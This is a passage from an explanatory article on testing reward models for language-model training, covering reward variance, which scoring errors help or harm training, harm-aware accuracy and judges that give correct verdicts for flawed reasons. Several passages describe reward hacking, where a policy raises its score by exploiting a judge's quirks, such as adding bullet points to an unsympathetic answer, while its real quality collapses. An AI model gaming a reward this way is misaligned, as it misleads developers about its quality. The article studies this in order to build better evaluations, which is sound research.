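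| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on each | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback answers | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth, squeezed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised the ground-truth score much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. Early in training, using one learned reward worked better than training on the ground truth. This advantage was temporary because the ground-truth score levels off sooner with a learned reward and may then fall.

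After one pass through the prompts, the improvement in ground-truth score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. But these figures come from six reward models, and the researchers built one of them to be accurate but train policies slowly, so the negative correlation for accuracy partly reflects that choice. The 95% confidence interval around 0.83 is also wide, from about 0.07 to 0.98.

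They then trained several policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families with four public reward models, whose scores on the first RewardBench ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The best reward model differed from policy to policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest benchmark score, but its rewards had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest gains as measured by its own rewards, but it was too inaccurate for those gains to carry over to the ground truth.

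Multiplying all the scores by 10 would raise the variance a hundredfold, but it isn't a reliable fix. Training estimates the direction of each policy update from a sample of answers. When the scores are close together, that estimate can be mostly noise, and multiplying the scores amplifies the noise too. Rescaling didn't change the pattern in preliminary experiments. Training reward models to leave wider gaps between chosen and rejected answers might work better, but Razin and colleagues leave that open.

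Best-of-N sampling depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't have this problem. This may be one reason benchmark scores predict best-of-N results better than they predict PPO results.

A developer can test for low variance without human labels by drawing perhaps ten answers per prompt from the policy, scoring them with each candidate reward on a common scale, and comparing the spread of the scores. High variance alone isn't enough, because random scores also vary widely, so the developer still needs to measure accuracy, ideally on the same answers.

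### Which mistakes matter

The formula for the logits also shows that some ranking mistakes matter much more than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* uses it to classify errors by their effect on training:

| Error in the reward | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful | Training can push the policy towards the bad answer |
| A bad answer gets a middling score and is more common than the best one | Harmful | The policy can get stuck on the bad answer for a long time |
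| An answer gets the wrong score, but one below the policy's average | Usually benign | The answer becomes less likely whatever its exact score |
| An answer that the policy almost never writes gets the wrong score | Benign | Such a rare answer hardly affects training |
| A mediocre answer scores too low and is more common than the best one | Can be beneficial | The policy doesn't get stuck on the mediocre answer |

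Giving the best answer a below-average score causes harm. The proof about rare answers covers only those below a certain probability, and that threshold shrinks exponentially as training gets longer.

Beneficial errors are the most surprising kind, and one of the study's examples shows how they work. A policy can give five answers. The best has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and three bad ones −1 each. The policy initially gives the best answer 5% of the time, the mediocre one 50% and each bad one 15%, so its average reward is 0. Training on the correct reward raises the mediocre answer's logit at a rate of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the best answer's at 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The mediocre answer gains so much faster that the best answer becomes less likely at first.

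Suppose the policy comes to write the mediocre answer 99% of the time and the best one 1% of the time. Its average reward is then about 0.8, so the best answer's logit rises at a rate of only 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. The rarer the best answer is at the start, the longer the policy keeps mostly writing the mediocre one, and this delay has no upper limit.

If the reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the initial average falls to −0.9. The best answer's logit then rises at 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095 and all the others fall, so the policy moves directly towards the best answer. But this reward ties the mediocre answer with each of the three bad ones, so it gets only four of the seven clear pairs right. Its accuracy is 57%, compared with 100% for the reward that got the policy stuck.

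The example treats the answers as unrelated. In a real language model, making one answer more likely also changes the probability of similar ones. Learning the mediocre answer may help the policy reach the best one if the two are similar, but the policy may never reach it if training toward the mediocre answer moves the model away from the best one.

The researchers found a similar effect when they trained the language model Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave partial credit, with half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a point only for satisfying both. A pair test would favour partial credit, since satisfying one constraint is better than satisfying neither. But when one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the policy to learn only that one. With the all-or-nothing reward, the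 policy learned both constraints in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. For some other pairs of constraints, however, the policy learned both quickly with partial credit.

### Harm-aware accuracy

A tester usually doesn't know the true value of each answer, so most errors are hard to classify. The exception is an error on answers with below-average scores, because finding it requires only the policy's average reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* therefore proposes harm-aware accuracy. It counts an item as correct if

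$$\max_k r(y_k^-) < \max\{r(y^+),\, \bar r\},$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred answer, the $y_k^-$ are the rejected ones, and $\bar r$ is the average reward of ten answers that the policy writes to the same prompt.

Suppose the preferred answer scores 0.3 and the rejected one 0.4, which an ordinary test counts as a miss. If the policy's average score is 0.9, harm-aware accuracy counts the pair as a hit, because training will tend to make both answers less likely. If the average is 0.2, the pair is still a miss. This rule can be too lenient when the preferred answer is excellent, because a below-average score will steer the policy away from it.

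The researchers trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, running every combination three times and using ArmoRM as the ground truth. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement in ground-truth score better than ordinary accuracy did, but all the correlations were below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving more weight to answers that the policy was likely to write didn't reliably help.

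In the published results for Llama 3.2 3B, the rank correlation is 0.14 for ordinary accuracy and 0.29 for harm-aware accuracy, both measured on the training prompts. It is −0.24 for ordinary accuracy on RewardBench 2 prompts, relabelled to match the ground truth. With 13 reward models, none of these figures is clearly different from zero. Harm-aware accuracy also did better than ordinary accuracy with another set of prompts and another ground truth, which is better evidence for it than these correlations.

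The reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score, 84.1, raised the 3B policy's ground-truth score by 0.24, while RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest, 30.6, raised it by 0.33. InternLM2 1.8B, which had done surprisingly well in the experiment by Ma and colleagues, raised the 3B policy's score by 0.22 but lowered the 1B policy's by 1.95. Its ordinary accuracy was 82.8% for both policies because the test pairs were the same. Its harm-aware accuracy was 89.2% for the 3B policy and 85.0% for the 1B policy, a small difference that was little indication of the failure.

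### The right verdict for the wrong reason

A generative reward model writes out its reasons, so a tester can check them as well as its verdict. A model that guesses between two answers is right half the time, so a correct verdict is weak evidence of good judgement. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that models often reached the right verdict on a pair of answers through a flawed critique. They seldom solved maths problems through flawed reasoning, because a guess is much less likely to be right on a maths problem.

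*R-Align* illustrates the problem with the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One answer offers sympathy and a bulleted list of advice, and the other gives a clinical explanation of anxiety. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic answer but cites the bullet points as its reason. If the bullet points did decide the verdict, a policy trained with this judge could raise its reward by adding them to an unsympathetic answer.

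The study compares two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, as judges in PPO training. Each judge trained a copy of Qwen3-8B, which earned 1 point when the judge preferred its answer to a reference answer and lost 1 point otherwise. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of maths, science, coding and general chat, while the quality of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

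Their benchmark accuracies had given no hint of this:

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3: accuracy | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| HelpSteer3: wrong reason, among correct verdicts | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs: accuracy | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| RewardBench 2: wrong reason, among correct verdicts | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE human votes: accuracy | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| PPE human votes: wrong reason, among correct verdicts | 36.9% | 62.4% |

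*R-Align* calls a correct verdict with a wrong reason "spurious correctness". Its fidelity score is the share of all items on which both the verdict and the reason are right. On HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B have similar accuracy (74.1% and 74.7%), but the reason is right for 60.0% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts and only 41.0% of RRM-32B's. Multiplying accuracy by these shares gives fidelity scores of 44.5% for Qwen3-14B and 30.6% for RRM-32B.

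Fidelity predicted policy quality much better than accuracy did, with correlations above 0.9 on all three benchmarks, compared with below 0.4 for accuracy. Much of this contrast comes from RRM-32B, one of the seven reward models compared. Without it, the published scores give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. Fidelity still predicts quality better on every benchmark, but accuracy does much better than the original figures suggest. The other six models also aren't independent, since they are three versions each of two Qwen3 models.

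The results also depend on one language model, Gemini 3 Pro, which both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether other models' reasons matched them. For HelpSteer3, it combined comments from human reviewers. For the other two benchmarks, it was told only which answer was preferred, so the reason it inferred may not have been the original rater's. Gemini 3 Pro also had the lowest rates of wrong reasons when it was tested as a judge, between 1.6% and 5.6%, perhaps partly because its reasons were compared with ones it had written. People checked 53 of its matching decisions and mostly agreed, but all 53 concerned one reward model's reasons on HelpSteer3.

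*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses human reasons more directly. It splits HelpSteer3 reviewers' comments into separate points and measures how many appear among a judge's five main reasons. One item asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the better answer. o3's reasons included the character limit and the missing product name, and matched three of the reviewer's four points, while o3-mini's reasons concerned emojis and labels and matched none. Across the benchmark, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's reasons covered only about half as many of the human points.

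A language model did the matching here too, but using a different one hardly changed the scores. Even the best judges covered only about 40% of the human points. Two careful people may give different reasons for the same choice, so full coverage isn't a realistic target.

A judge's written reasons also may not have determined its verdict. It could choose an answer for its length and then write a sound justification. Editing the answers can help settle this. If the judge still prefers the sympathetic answer without its bullet points, the bullet points didn't decide the verdict. Scalar reward models write no reasons, so of these two tests, only editing the answers works for them.

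### Training judges to give better reasons

Developers usually train generative reward models, or judges, by rewarding correct verdicts. *R-Align*, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* and a follow-up from late 2026 all found that this made the judges' reasons worse. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge that lists criteria, compares the two answers on each one, and then gives an overall verdict. A separate model checks each comparison without being given the overall verdict, so the judge can't get full reward just by rating the answer it picked as better on every criterion.

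The table gives each study's own measure of the judge's reasons. The first row comes from *R-Align*, the second from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* and the third from the follow-up:

| Measure, on HelpSteer3 | Before this training | Rewarded for verdicts only | Rewarded for verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts with the wrong reason | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| Human points covered | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
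| Correct comparisons on single criteria | 58.6% | 54.3% | 65.8% |

An ordinary accuracy test would not have detected the decline, because training on verdicts alone raised accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5% in the first study and from 72.8% to 74.9% in the third.

*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), another follow-up, points to a cause. If a judge gets the verdict on a pair right in all eight attempts, every attempt earns the same reward, so training can't favour the one with the best reasons. This is the problem of low reward variance again, now in training the judge. *RIGHTDIFF* multiplies the reward for a correct verdict by a score for how many of the important differences the judge identified, so careful and careless attempts earn different rewards.

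Rewarding the reasons alone doesn't work. When Wang and colleagues tried it, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

Better reasons led to better policies in these studies, though the gains varied. In *R-Align*, the policy averaged 61.7 across eight tests with a 14-billion-parameter judge trained on verdicts and reasons, 59.4 with one trained on verdicts alone, and 59.1 with the original judge. In Wang and colleagues' study, the score rose from 62.0% to 69.1% on creative writing, but only from 19.1% to 21.2% on hard prompts, where the margins of error overlap. Both follow-ups also report better policies, but they used DPO, which gives the policy less opportunity to exploit a judge's mistakes than PPO does.

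Improvements in a judge's reasons may not transfer well to new subjects. The judge trained by Wang and colleagues covered more of the points humans raised, by 12 percentage points on HelpSteer3 but only 1.4 on a separate creative-writing benchmark.

### What this means for a reusable test set

A public benchmark gives each reward model one score, whatever policy a developer plans to train. Reward variance and harm-aware accuracy must be measured separately for every combination of reward model and policy. In the experiment with 13 reward models and four policies, that means 52 scores instead of 13.

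The extra computing is modest. With 500 prompts and ten answers each, a developer generates 5,000 answers per policy, and every candidate reward model can score the same answers. By comparison, a single training run in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* generated nearly 80,000.

New human labels cost much more than reusing a fixed set of pairs, but the fixed set can be a poor substitute. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models. The one trained only on UltraFeedback was the most accurate on UltraFeedback answers and the least accurate on the policy's own answers. Without a known ground truth, people would have to rank that policy's answers to detect this, and then rank the next policy's answers too.

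Reference reasons are easier to reuse because they belong to the test pair and don't depend on the policy, but the damage from a wrong reason varies with the policy being trained. If a policy already puts bullet points in every answer, a judge's fixed bonus for them adds the same amount to every score and has no effect on training. The same bonus can skew the training of a policy that uses them only some of the time.

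Developers could make scores comparable again by agreeing on a few standard policies for testing, but results for one policy may not apply to another. InternLM2 1.8B improved one Llama 3.2 model but made a smaller one from the same family much worse. Using a fixed benchmark only to narrow the choice of reward models can also exclude useful ones. A minimum score of 60 on RewardBench 2 would have excluded RM-Gemma-2B, which gave the 3B policy its second-largest improvement.
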